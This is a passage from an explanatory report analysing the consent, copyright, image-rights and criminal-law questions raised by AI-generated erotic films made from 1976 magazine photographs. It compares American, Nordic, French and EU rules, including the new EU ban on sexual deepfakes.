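Levy reasoned, however, that if someone changed a picture enough in "situation, emphasis, background or context", it would no longer be the same picture, and the consent wouldn't apply to it. A jury would have to decide whether Springs had gone that far. The case is therefore sometimes useful to critics of Sh(AI)ved, but it established only that a jury could find that Russell's release didn't cover the bedsheet advertisement.

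The films would probably do badly under this test. Russell described changes to the man beside her, his book and the text around the picture. Multiformat changed what the models themselves do and gave them lines to speak.

An older case that Levy cited, Sinclair v. Postal Telegraph, is closer still. A telegraph company altered a picture of an actor, taken during the shooting of a film, to show him telegraphing his admirers about where they could see the film. The company argued that the actor's contract allowed it to use his picture in advertising. The court answered that even if it did, nothing showed he had authorised any picture "except a true one". Adding new matter to a photograph made a different picture from the one he had posed for. The actor complained about a single, fairly harmless invented act, whereas a film with dialogue contains many invented acts.

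Part of Russell's case was libel, and her career depended on a reputation for good taste. Someone who had already posed for an erotic magazine would find it harder to show that a tame film had damaged their reputation, which favours Cultpix. But Levy's point about altered pictures doesn't depend on reputation, so it would also apply to an erotic model.

Some releases did allow alterations. In Carlson v. Hillman Periodicals, which Levy also discussed, a magazine retouched a model's picture to remove all her hair and printed a joke about it underneath. Her release permitted pictures that were "composite or distorted in character or form". An appeal court decided that these words were ambiguous and that the magazine's reading of them might be right. It allowed witnesses to help explain what the parties had meant.

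If the 1976 releases contained a clause like that, Cultpix would have a real argument. It would still have to persuade a court that "distorted" meant more than the retouching and montage familiar in the 1970s, and the witnesses who could help would now be old or dead.

### Licences older than the technology

A release from 1976 could not have mentioned generative AI. American courts have had to decide whether old contracts cover later inventions, and two appeals courts disagreed in cases about film music.

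In May 1969 Herbert Cohen licensed a piece of music for the film "Medium Cool". Paramount later acquired the rights in the film and sold about 2,725 videocassettes of it, and Cohen sued. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, Judge Hug (1988) held that the licence did not cover the cassettes. It let the producers record the music in any medium but show the film only on television and in cinemas and similar places, and Cohen kept every other right. Paramount argued that people watch cassettes on a television. Hug replied that people with cassettes choose what to watch and when, whereas broadcasters decide what is on television. Home video recorders were unknown in 1969, so Cohen could not have had them in mind and the producers could not have paid for the right to use them.

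Hug contrasted this with a 1973 licence for four songs in "American Graffiti", which allowed the producers to show the film by any means "now or hereafter known". A lower court had held that those words covered videocassettes, even though the licence didn't mention them.

Ten years later, Leval (1998) considered a much older contract in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company*. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed "The Rite of Spring" to Disney for $6,000, and Disney used it in "Fantasia". The film's 1991 video release brought in more than $360 million. Stravinsky's licence had no clause about future technology and reserved all the rights he had not granted, but Leval held that it covered video. Disney had the right to record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for a motion picture, and Leval found that the natural reading of those words included a motion picture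 on a cassette. He placed the responsibility for negotiating any limit on Stravinsky.

Leval gave Disney only a partial victory. The licence also contained a condition about performing the music in licensed theatres, and the court sent the dispute over that condition back for trial.

The wording mattered in both cases but only partly explains the results. Both licences allowed recording in any medium and reserved the remaining rights, although Cohen's also listed where people could show the film. The judges disagreed about who should bear the risk of an unforeseen invention. Hug thought copyright law exists to protect authors, so an unclear licence should not give away a new market. Leval objected to favouring either side. He argued that the parties' intentions are little help when neither had considered the question, and that after several decades the people and papers that might reveal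 those intentions are often gone.

That last observation fits the 1976 photographs well. Under Hug's approach, a release that didn't mention future technology would probably not cover AI films. Under Leval's, the model would lose if the wording could reasonably be read to cover them, and a model who had signed a standard form in a photographer's studio had little power to negotiate an exception.

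But both cases were about selling an existing film in a new format. The equivalent here would be Cultpix streaming scans of the magazine. A clause about means "hereafter known" would help with that because it governs how people may show a picture, but it doesn't obviously cover making the people in the picture do something new.

A separate clause in Stravinsky's contract let Disney adapt, cut and add to the music at its "uncontrolled discretion". Disney shortened the piece from 34 minutes to about 22.5 and reordered some sections. A release with a similar clause, written to include films, would be the best document Cultpix could produce. The table applies the reasoning in these cases to some possible wordings of a 1976 release.

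| Possible wording | What it would clearly allow | Whether it would cover the AI films |
|---|---|---|
| Publication in one named magazine | Printing the photographs in that magazine | No |
| Unrestricted use by the photographer and later buyers, as in Russell's form | Selling the original photographs to Multiformat or Cultpix | Probably not, if the films change the pictures substantially |
| Use by any means now known or invented later | Streaming the original photographs | Probably not on its own, because it is about how people show the pictures |
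| Use in composite or distorted form, as in Carlson's | Retouching and montage | Arguable, and a court would want evidence of what the parties meant |
| Any changes or additions, in still pictures or films | Films based on the photographs | Probably, unless the law limits such a broad consent |

### Why the American cases don't settle it

None of these decisions binds a Nordic court. Levy applied a New York statute that requires written consent before anyone uses a person's picture for advertising or trade. Hug and Leval interpreted music licences, whereas a model who signs a release permits the use of their own appearance.

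The American reading of Disney's contract might not hold in other countries. FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney’s Fantasia On Videocassettes*, a lawyer's commentary on the case, notes that the claims against Disney arose under the laws of at least 18 countries, and that some countries may not recognise a grant of rights in future technologies. It adds that a court might use the law of the country where the parties made the contract to decide how far a grant extends. Applying that rule to Sh(AI)ved would require knowing where the models and the photographer made their agreement, and nobody has named the country.

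Courts in Sweden and Norway could also treat spoken promises differently. Levy excluded them because the written form was complete and clear. Swedish and Norwegian courts generally let the parties bring any relevant evidence, so they might at least hear a model's account of what the photographer had said.

The reasoning in these cases is still useful because it separates permission to sell a photograph from permission to change it, and permission to show it on a new machine from permission to create new scenes. A Nordic judge would probably find those distinctions sensible, even if the rules for applying them were different.

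### Lena Forsén and consent that changes

A signed release records what a person agreed to on the day they signed it. Lena Forsén, the Swedish model whose Playboy picture became a test image, is one of the few 1970s models whose later views are also on record.

Forsén was the centrefold in the November 1972 issue. A few months later Alexander Sawchuk, at the University of Southern California, scanned part of the picture for a researcher who needed something to test software on. According to *How a photo from Playboy became part of scientific culture* (Dee, 2014), scanners were rare then, and researchers also wanted to try their methods on the same few pictures so that they could compare results. The scan was 512 pixels square and covered only the top five inches of the page, so it showed Forsén's face, hat and a bare shoulder. The university gave copies to visitors, and the picture spread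 from there, according to Digital Camera World's *The patron saint of JPEG has been cancelled* (2024).

Playboy could have stopped this by enforcing its copyright. It threatened a journal in 1992 but then gave up. Slashdot's *Playboy Image From 1972 Gets Ban From IEEE Computer Journals* quotes Eileen Kent, a Playboy vice-president, explaining that the company had decided to "exploit" the picture's fame. That decision was about Playboy's own rights and publicity, so the researchers couldn't infer from it whether Forsén minded.

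For a long time, Forsén apparently didn't object to how her picture was used. She spoke at an imaging conference in 1997 and went to another in Quebec in 2015. In January 2019 she said she was proud of the picture but wished she had been paid more for it. But in "Losing Lena", a documentary released that November, she said she had retired from modelling long ago and added, "It's time I retired from tech, too."

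By then people had been criticising the picture for more than twenty years, mostly because they thought it made women in the field feel unwelcome. Dee, who works on computer vision, saw it six times in one day of talks at a 2013 conference. She found 18 copies on her computer, although she had never deliberately downloaded one. Still, she couldn't get very annoyed about it, and thought even the full centrefold was "very tame indeed by today's standards".

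Gramfors says almost exactly the same thing about the photographs behind Sh(AI)ved, and Dee may well be right about the centrefold. But five years later Forsén wanted people to stop using even the cropped version, so how tame the picture looked to other people was a poor guide to what she would want.

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, announced that new papers could not include the picture from 1 April 2024 (404 Media, *Scientific Journal Bans Images of ‘Lena,’ Researchers’ Favorite Centerfold*). In a summary of its policies, IEEE (2024) attributes the ban to Forsén's wishes and the aim of keeping out material that people could see as degrading to women. Some other journals had already banned the picture, so it's hard to know how much difference her request made.

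The computer scientist Aleksandr Romanov, in Communications of the ACM's *In Memory of Lenna*, called the bans an example of cancel culture and hypocritical in the age of TikTok and OnlyFans. A reader agreed that nothing was wrong with the picture but replied that Forsén's wish deserved respect. The reply seems right insofar as her wish is a reason to stop using the picture even for someone who finds it charming. Cultpix's defenders could likewise think the 1976 photographs are innocent and still want to know what the models think of the films.

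A model shouldn't be able to cancel an old agreement whenever they like, because publishers could then never safely sell back issues, and libraries might have to cut pages out of their magazines. IEEE's rule avoids this by applying only to new papers, which leaves decades of articles with the picture unchanged. Researchers can also easily find another test image.

Sh(AI)ved is an easier case. The models can object to the films without withdrawing consent to the magazine, because Multiformat made the films half a century later. Asking the models before production started would not have affected any existing work. Some of them might have been as proud of their pictures as Forsén was in January 2019, and others might have felt as she did that November.

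Forsén's case is also milder than that of the Sh(AI)ved models in most respects. Researchers blurred, sharpened and compressed her picture, but they didn't turn it into a new sexual performance, and the crop removed most of the nudity. If a model's later wishes matter for a cropped photograph of a face and a shoulder, they should matter more for an erotic film. Forsén was worse off in one respect, because her name was attached to the picture and image researchers used it widely. The Sh(AI)ved models are anonymous, which gives them some protection but also makes it hard for them to do what Forsén did.

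### Why the models' ages need records

No report on Sh(AI)ved alleges that the films involve anyone under 18. But a careful film-maker would want proof that everyone in the photographs was an adult, and the magazine's date doesn't prove their ages.

*The Legalisation of Child Pornography in Sweden and What Followed (1969-1999)* (Svanberg, 2023) describes how Sweden legalised all printed pornography from 17 February 1971 without setting a minimum age for the people shown. Denmark had made a similar reform in 1969. Sweden did not introduce a partial ban on sexual pictures of children until 1980, the same year Denmark banned their commercial sale. Even if a Swedish or Danish magazine was legal when it came out in 1976, that therefore does not prove anything about the models' ages.

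Norway, by contrast, banned all pornography throughout this period. If the source was a magazine sold openly there, the pictures were presumably mild enough to fall outside the ban, but that wouldn't prove how old anyone was.

Swedish publishers may also have had little reason to keep good records. Svanberg cites research by Klara Arnberg, who found that until the mid-1990s the Swedish debate was mainly about pornography's effects on its consumers and third parties, rather than on the people in it. A publisher who expected no questions about the models could easily have thrown the paperwork away.

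Whether any release a model signed was binding could depend on when the photographs were taken, because Sweden lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 on 1 July 1974. A 19-year-old photographed in 1976 was legally an adult, but if the magazine had bought older pictures, taken in 1973 for example, a 19-year-old in them would have been a minor at the time.

Age is also a more basic gap in the record than the others. People could argue about what a vague release covered, but if a model turned out to have been a child, no release could establish consent, because children can't consent to erotic photographs.

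American law now requires anyone who produces sexually explicit pictures of real people to verify the performers' ages in advance. Under section 2257 of title 18 of the US Code, the producer must check each performer's identity document, record the performer's legal name and date of birth, and keep the records for inspection. The rule applies to pictures made after 1 November 1990, so it would not have covered a 1976 photo shoot even in the United States. The records also would not show that the performers had agreed to an AI film. But the rule is a reasonable standard for anyone reusing old erotica, because it requires documents rather than a guess based on appearance.

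Similar documents could exist for the 1976 models. Russell's release had a space for her social security number. Swedish, Norwegian and Danish identity numbers begin with a date of birth, so if the magazine's bookkeeper wrote one down when paying a model, that entry would show the model's age. It would also support Cultpix's claim about payment and make it much easier to find the model and ask about the films.

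## What the law says

No court has ruled on Sh(AI)ved, and there is no public sign that any authority has investigated it. Its legal position depends on who owns the 1976 photographs, what control the models have over their likenesses, and whether making or distributing the films is an offence. These questions are separate, so a company could own every right in a photograph and still break the law by turning the person in it into a character in a sex film.

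The answers also vary by country. Multiformat is Norwegian, Cultpix is Swedish and the launch took place in France. The United States is a possible market because an American label already sells other Klubb Super 8 discs. Denmark matters mainly because a Danish court has convicted someone in a fairly similar case, and partly because the magazine may have been Danish.

### Who owns the photographs

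Copyright in a picture normally belongs first to the photographer, and the model has no share in it. Section 49a of Sweden's Copyright Act gives the person who took a photograph the exclusive right to copy and publish it, in original or altered form and by any technique. That wording easily covers animation with AI. If the copyright was still in force, Multiformat needed permission from the photographer or whoever had acquired the rights.

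A licence from the magazine's publisher might not be enough. The publisher may have bought only the right to print the pictures, and under section 28 of the same Act, someone who acquires copyright in a work may not alter it or pass the rights on unless the contract allows it.

The copyright in some of the photographs may be about to expire. Sweden protects an ordinary photograph for 50 years after the year in which it was taken, so a picture from 1976 is protected until the end of 2026. If the magazine printed a picture taken in 1975, that protection had already ended when Cultpix released the films. A photograph creative enough to count as an artistic work is protected until 70 years after the photographer's death, and a carefully posed studio picture might qualify. Norway protects ordinary photographs for 50 years or until 15 years after the photographer's death, whichever is later.

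From 1 January 2027, anyone in Sweden may be free to copy some of the source photographs. This would solve Multiformat's copyright problem for those pictures, but it wouldn't affect the models' rights, which come from other laws.

### Norway's right to one's own image

Section 104 of Norway's Copyright Act, in force since 1 July 2018, forbids reproducing or publicly showing a photograph of someone without that person's consent. Its exceptions include pictures of current public interest and pictures in which the person is only a minor element. Neither fits Sh(AI)ved well. The models are the main subject of the films, and a general interest in 1970s erotica doesn't create a current interest in a particular unknown model.

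The section doesn't mention AI, so a court would have to decide whether a generated clip still reproduces the photograph. It probably does, at least while the photographed face and body remain recognisable. Norwegian judges can also rely on an older principle. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped "To mistenkelige personer" ("Two Suspicious Persons"), a feature film about a real double killing, because it intruded on the private life of one of the convicted men, even though an actor played him. The same principle could presumably protect a model from an AI portrayal.

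A ruling on consent is harder to predict. If a model signed a release for unrestricted use of the pictures, a Norwegian judge would have to decide whether permission to use a picture includes permission to create a new scene. American judges faced much the same question when they interpreted old releases. If the model agreed only to appear in the magazine, Cultpix has little basis for arguing that the model consented to the films.

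The protection lasts 15 years from the end of the year the person died. In 2026 it covers models who died in 2011 or later. Protection for models who died in 2010 ended on 1 January 2026, a few months before the release.

### Sweden and France

Sweden has no general right to one's own image. The Act on Names and Pictures in Advertising, in force since 1 January 1979, requires consent only when a business uses someone's name or picture in marketing. Under the Act, a model might have a claim over the still that Cultpix posted on X, because it advertised the Sh(AI)ved collection, but not over the film it came from. A release that permitted advertising, as many did, would weaken that claim.

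French courts recognise a general right to one's image, which they derive from the protection of private life in article 9 of the Civil Code. They usually treat consent as covering only the use the person agreed to, so old permission for a magazine would be a weak basis for a film. But the right ends at death. Relatives of a dead model could sue only over harm to themselves, for instance if a film intruded on their private lives or grief.

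### Denmark's likeness bill

Danish law already prevents businesses from using a person's picture commercially without consent, under an unwritten principle that the Supreme Court applied in a 1965 case about Buster Larsen. On 8 October 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a broader bill that would stop people sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), Stampe hoped it would take effect at the new year. The plan had already been delayed, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had said in January that it expected the new rules in July.

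Someone turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told reporters that she found it very intrusive, even if the video carried a satire label. Multiformat did much the same to its models, but its films were erotic.

The government's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* explains how such a rule would work, though the wording of the October bill may differ. It would protect every natural person, including foreigners, until 50 years after the year of their death. Even a model who died in 1977, soon after the magazine appeared, would be protected until the end of 2027. Imitating an ordinary person's characteristics would carry no criminal penalty, but the person imitated could claim compensation and use the EU's Digital Services Act to have the imitation removed from online platforms.

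One possible defence for Cultpix would be the draft's exemption for satire and social criticism. Gramfors could argue that the films comment on changing attitudes to nudity, but this is a weak argument for a film that viewers watch mainly as erotica. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps a similar exemption, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others.

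A better defence is that Cultpix put "AI" in the title. Under the draft, an imitation is "realistic" only if people are likely to confuse it with a genuine picture of the person, and one that clearly states it is digitally generated normally won't meet that test. The rule might therefore not cover labelled erotica made from a real person's photograph, even though a label doesn't help a model who objects to having had no choice.

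The draft would also leave the effect of a 1976 release unclear, because its main changes would apply only to agreements made after the law takes effect.

### The Danish conviction of November 2025

On 10 November 2025 the district court in Frederiksberg, Denmark, sentenced a 40-year-old man for sharing nude and sex scenes from Danish films and television series. The actresses had agreed to perform those scenes, so this is the most useful case for judging Cultpix's claim that paid performers had consented.

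The man took clips from the productions, then cropped and lightened them to emphasise the sex and nudity. He uploaded them to a porn site and linked to them from a Reddit group with about 6,000 members. He named the actresses, described the sexual content and invited requests for particular women. Between March 2022 and May 2023 he shared 347 clips of more than 100 actresses, and people viewed them 4.2 million times before they were removed.

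He pleaded guilty on 31 October, as Rights Alliance's *Man found guilty in historic case involving sharing of nude scenes* (2025) recounts. He received a suspended sentence of seven months in prison and 120 hours of community service, and the court left claims for damages to a separate civil case. Rights Alliance's *Convicted in historical case concerning sharing of nude scenes* (2025) describes the judgment as probably the first criminal conviction in Denmark for violating the right of respect, a performer's or author's legal right to object to degrading alteration or use of their work. (The Rights Alliance is not a neutral observer. It had reported the man to the police in 2023 on behalf of actors, directors, producers and broadcasters.)

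The case shows that reusing a nude scene can be unlawful even if the performer was paid, agreed to the nudity and knew that the public would see it. The actresses had agreed to scenes that were part of a story, and those scenes took on a different meaning when they were cropped, labelled with the actresses' names and put on a porn site. Cultpix's reply about paid performers is therefore not a complete defence for Cultpix, just as it would not have been for this man.

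But he had no licence to edit or share the scenes, as the prosecutor, Jan Østergaard, stressed, so he would have infringed copyright whatever they showed. His seven-month sentence also covered 25 terabytes of films and series that he had shared on an illegal file-sharing service, and it's impossible to tell how much of it was for violating the right of respect. Multiformat's position is considerably better if it obtained a licence for the photographs, but nobody has reported whether it did.

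Even a licensed use might still infringe the right of respect. Under section 3 of Denmark's Copyright Act, authors can waive that right only for uses that are limited in nature and extent, and the Act gives performers similar protection. A publisher who sold the photographs to Multiformat probably could not have waived the right on the models' behalf.

The larger difficulty is that the models may not have a right of respect at all. Danish law gives this right to performers of literary or artistic works, such as film actors. Someone who poses for a photograph usually isn't performing a work, though a model who acted out a written story for a photo spread might be able to argue otherwise. The Danish draft act would extend performers' rights to artists whose acts are not works, but it is unclear whether a magazine model would count as such an artist.

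The context also changed more in the Danish case, from drama to pornography, whereas Multiformat turned erotic photographs into erotic films. But the convicted man only cropped and brightened scenes the actresses had really performed, without making them do or say anything new.

### Criminal offences involving sexual images

French law has the clearest offence. Article 226-8-1 of the Penal Code, which parliament added in May 2024, makes it a crime to show the public or a third party AI-generated sexual content that reproduces a person's image or words without that person's consent. The maximum is two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, rising to three years and €75,000 for publication online.

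This offence is bad for Cultpix because it doesn't require proof that anyone suffered harm and has no exception for labelled content, although the neighbouring article on non-sexual AI imitations does have one. Putting "AI" in the title would therefore be no defence if the films are sexual and the models didn't consent.

Whether anyone committed this offence at Cannes depends on who saw the films there and how explicit they are, and no outlet has reported either. A court would also have to decide whether consent from 1976 counts. The article most naturally requires consent to the AI content itself, but the defence could argue that a broadly worded release covers it. French courts interpret criminal laws strictly, so it is doubtful that the article protects someone who has died.

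Swedish law is harder to apply. Chapter 4, section 6c of the Criminal Code, in force since 1 January 2018, sets a maximum of two years in prison for intruding on someone's private life by spreading certain pictures, including pictures of the person's sex life or naked body. The pictures must be likely to cause the person serious harm, and spreading them is not a crime if it was justifiable in the circumstances. A prosecutor would have to show that a film was likely to cause serious harm to a model who had already sold nude pictures to a magazine. That is possible, especially if the film adds sex acts, but it would be easier to show if the person had never posed nude.

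Sweden's constitution also restricts prosecutions of registered online publishers to a listed set of offences. If Cultpix has a publishing certificate, this could limit which charges a prosecutor could bring.

Norway has had a similar offence since 1 July 2021. Section 267a of its Penal Code makes it a crime to share, without a right to do so, pictures, films or recordings that are offensive or plainly private, such as those showing someone's sex life or intimate body parts. The usual maximum sentence is one year in prison. It is uncertain whether a Norwegian court would treat an AI film based on a published photograph as private.

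In Denmark, section 264e of the Criminal Code already applies to people who improperly manipulate someone's appearance using that person's name or picture and then share the result. Making sexual material of this kind can be an offence even if it is never shared. The maximum sentence is six months. According to the draft act's survey of existing law, lawmakers meant the word "improperly" to leave room for some parodies and artistic uses. Section 264d, on private images, expressly covers people who have died, but it probably doesn't apply to pictures that a magazine sold openly in 1976.

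EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to criminalise the publication of manipulated material that makes a person appear to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, if the person didn't consent and serious harm is likely. The directive has been in force since June 2024, but states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law, and nobody can prosecute Cultpix under the directive itself. It binds Sweden and France, but not Denmark, which opted out, or Norway, which is outside the EU.

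### The American TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in the United States on 19 May 2025. For adults, it bans publishing intimate pictures, real or faked, without the person's consent if the publisher intends harm or the publication causes it. Psychological harm is enough. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a commentary by a Swedish law firm, summarises the ban slightly too narrowly, as covering only publication with a motive to cause harm.

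For an AI film of an adult, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the person is identifiable and that the film, viewed as a whole, looks authentic to a reasonable person. A prominent label might therefore help Cultpix. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the film's subject is not a matter of public concern and that the person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting.

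That last condition helps Cultpix more than anything else in the laws discussed here. The models voluntarily exposed their bodies in a paid magazine shoot, which is a commercial setting. Publishing a film that shows only the nudity already in the photograph may therefore not be an offence. But if the film adds a sex act, the model never exposed "what is depicted", and the condition no longer protects the publisher.

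The Act's criminal part applies to online publication, so it would cover streaming to American viewers but not the sale of discs and tapes. Another part requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply, the same day UNI reported the launch of Sh(AI)ved. This duty mainly applies to sites that carry their users' material, such as X. A service like Cultpix, which chooses its own films, is probably exempt. According to Digital Watch, the Act treats real and synthetic images alike because the harm to the person doesn't depend on whether an image is authentic.

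The Act would do little for a model's family, because it doesn't mention the dead. Some American states protect people's likenesses after death, but these laws mostly benefit people whose likenesses had commercial value, such as film stars. An anonymous magazine model would struggle to qualify.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied in the EU since May 2018 and in Norway since July 2018. It covers a picture or an AI imitation of a person if someone could in practice identify them. Feeding a photograph of an identifiable model into an image-to-video system therefore counts as processing personal data, and Multiformat would need a legal basis for it. The rules are stricter for data about a person's sex life.

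A release from 1976 would rarely meet the regulation's standard for consent, which must be specific and informed. Multiformat might instead argue that the models made the photographs public themselves. That argument is plausible for the photographs but much less so for the sexual behaviour invented for the films.

The regulation also lets countries make exceptions for artistic expression, and both Norway and Sweden have done so. If the films count as artistic expression, most of the regulation's requirements may not apply, so the outcome of a complaint is uncertain. A defender would say the films obviously count, since Sh(AI)ved is a collection with a stated theme.

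The dead have almost no protection under these rules. The regulation does not cover them, but it lets each country decide whether to protect their data. Denmark extends data protection for ten years after death. Sweden and Norway have no comparable general rule.

### The EU's new ban on making sexual deepfakes

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, added a specific ban on sexual deepfakes to the EU's AI Act. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, more than six months after the release of Sh(AI)ved.

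The ban applies to companies that supply AI systems for this purpose or without reasonable safeguards, and to their users. Without consent, a user may not deliberately generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". No release from 1976 could plausibly meet this requirement, so anyone who wanted to make a second collection of such films for the EU market would have to ask the models for consent.

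The ban probably doesn't cover the existing films. It applies to using an AI system, and Multiformat had finished using one by May. Cultpix doesn't use an AI system by streaming a finished film. The ban could apply to new scenes or substantial new edits made with AI.

The regulation also has an exception that seems to closely fit Cultpix's "motion and sound" defence. Altering material that is already intimate doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. Its introductory text gives examples such as changing the background or increasing the contrast.

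If a photograph shows a nude woman facing the camera and the AI makes her smile and tilt her head, the exception arguably applies, because the film shows no more of her body than the photograph did and she isn't doing anything sexual. The exception clearly doesn't apply if the photograph shows her from behind and the AI turns her round, revealing breasts that the photograph hid. Nor does it apply if the AI changes a posed embrace into intercourse.

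The ban might cover even the clip of the smiling woman. The exception is for manipulation, but the ban also covers generation, and image-to-video software generates almost every frame. A strict reading would therefore ban the clip. The introductory text suggests a more lenient reading, because it describes the ban as applying only when someone uses AI to increase nudity or explicitness. No court has yet decided which reading is correct.

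An inaccurate voice or face wouldn't exempt a film from the ban. The regulation's test is whether the depiction is credible, so it doesn't have to fully match the person's real voice or appearance. Multiformat therefore couldn't avoid the ban on the grounds that it had invented the voices.

The word "identifiable" is a more serious limit. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) cites the women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz, who criticised the word for setting a higher threshold for protection. It is unclear whether a model whom only her sister would recognise is legally identifiable. It is equally unclear whether the ban protects the dead. If it does, nobody can make such a film of a dead person who left no suitable consent. Otherwise, this rule doesn't stop anyone from using their images.

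Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, with a lower cap for small companies. The AI Act could apply to Multiformat even though it is in Norway, because the Act also covers users of AI outside the EU if people use the results in the EU. Applying the Act within Norway itself requires further steps under the European Economic Area agreement.

### Labelling

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they used it. The July changes gave some software suppliers until December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but ComplexDiscovery points out that users of AI got no extension for their duty to disclose.

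The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Sh(AI)ved would probably qualify, even if no viewer could name the people photographed. If a work is clearly artistic or fictional, its makers must still disclose the use of AI, but they can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing, for example in the opening titles.

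Cultpix would easily meet this duty, since it has been open about using AI. It is unclear whether the duty applies to films finished before August.

Someone who complies perfectly with Article 50(4) may still commit the French offence.

### How the rules apply to four models

The table applies these rules to four imaginary models in films that show realistic nudity or sex. One signed a release that allows unrestricted use of the photographs but doesn't mention films or AI. The other three agreed only to appear in the magazine. The unidentifiable model is alive, but nobody could recognise or trace her. The dead model, who was identifiable, died in 2015 and left no instructions about such films.

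| Rule | Living, broad release | Living, no release | Unidentifiable | Died in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: right to one's own image | Uncertain, because the release may not cover new scenes | Probably breached | Uncertain, and hard to enforce | Probably breached; protection lasts until the end of 2030 |
| Norway: private images offence | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably no offence | Uncertain |
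| Sweden: pictures in advertising | Probably allowed for the original photographs; uncertain for AI stills | Probably breached by publicity stills | Probably no claim | Uncertain |
| Sweden: private images offence | Probably no offence | Uncertain, because serious harm must be likely | Probably no offence | Probably no offence |
| France: sexual deepfake offence | Uncertain | Probably an offence if shown or streamed in France | Uncertain | Uncertain |
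| United States: TAKE IT DOWN Act | Uncertain, but the release helps the publisher | Uncertain; likelier if the film adds sex acts and causes harm | No offence | Probably no offence |
| Data protection law | Uncertain, because of the exception for art | Uncertain, because of the exception for art | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EU ban, for films made since 2 December 2026 | Probably breached if the film adds nudity or sexual activity | Probably breached if the film adds nudity or sexual activity | Does not apply | Uncertain |
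| EU labelling duty, since 2 August 2026 | Label probably required | Label probably required | Label probably required | Label probably required |
| Denmark: likeness bill, not yet in force | Uncertain | Probably breached unless clearly labelled | Probably no claim | Probably breached unless clearly labelled; protection until the end of 2065 |

A living model who signed no release has the strongest case almost everywhere. A broad release helps Cultpix under the older laws, but under the EU ban it gives very little protection to anyone who makes new films. If the model has died, the country matters more than the release. Norwegian law would still protect her, while in France the civil right to one's image ends at death.

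Under the Danish offence of manipulating a person's appearance, the victim normally has to prosecute privately, although public prosecutors can sometimes act at the victim's request. National authorities are largely responsible for enforcing the EU ban, but only eight member states had designated theirs when the European Parliament voted in June. To sue over Sh(AI)ved, a model would have to find out that the films exist and then tell a court that she is the person in them. If she has kept her appearance in the magazine secret for fifty years, identifying herself could be worse for her than leaving the films unchallenged.
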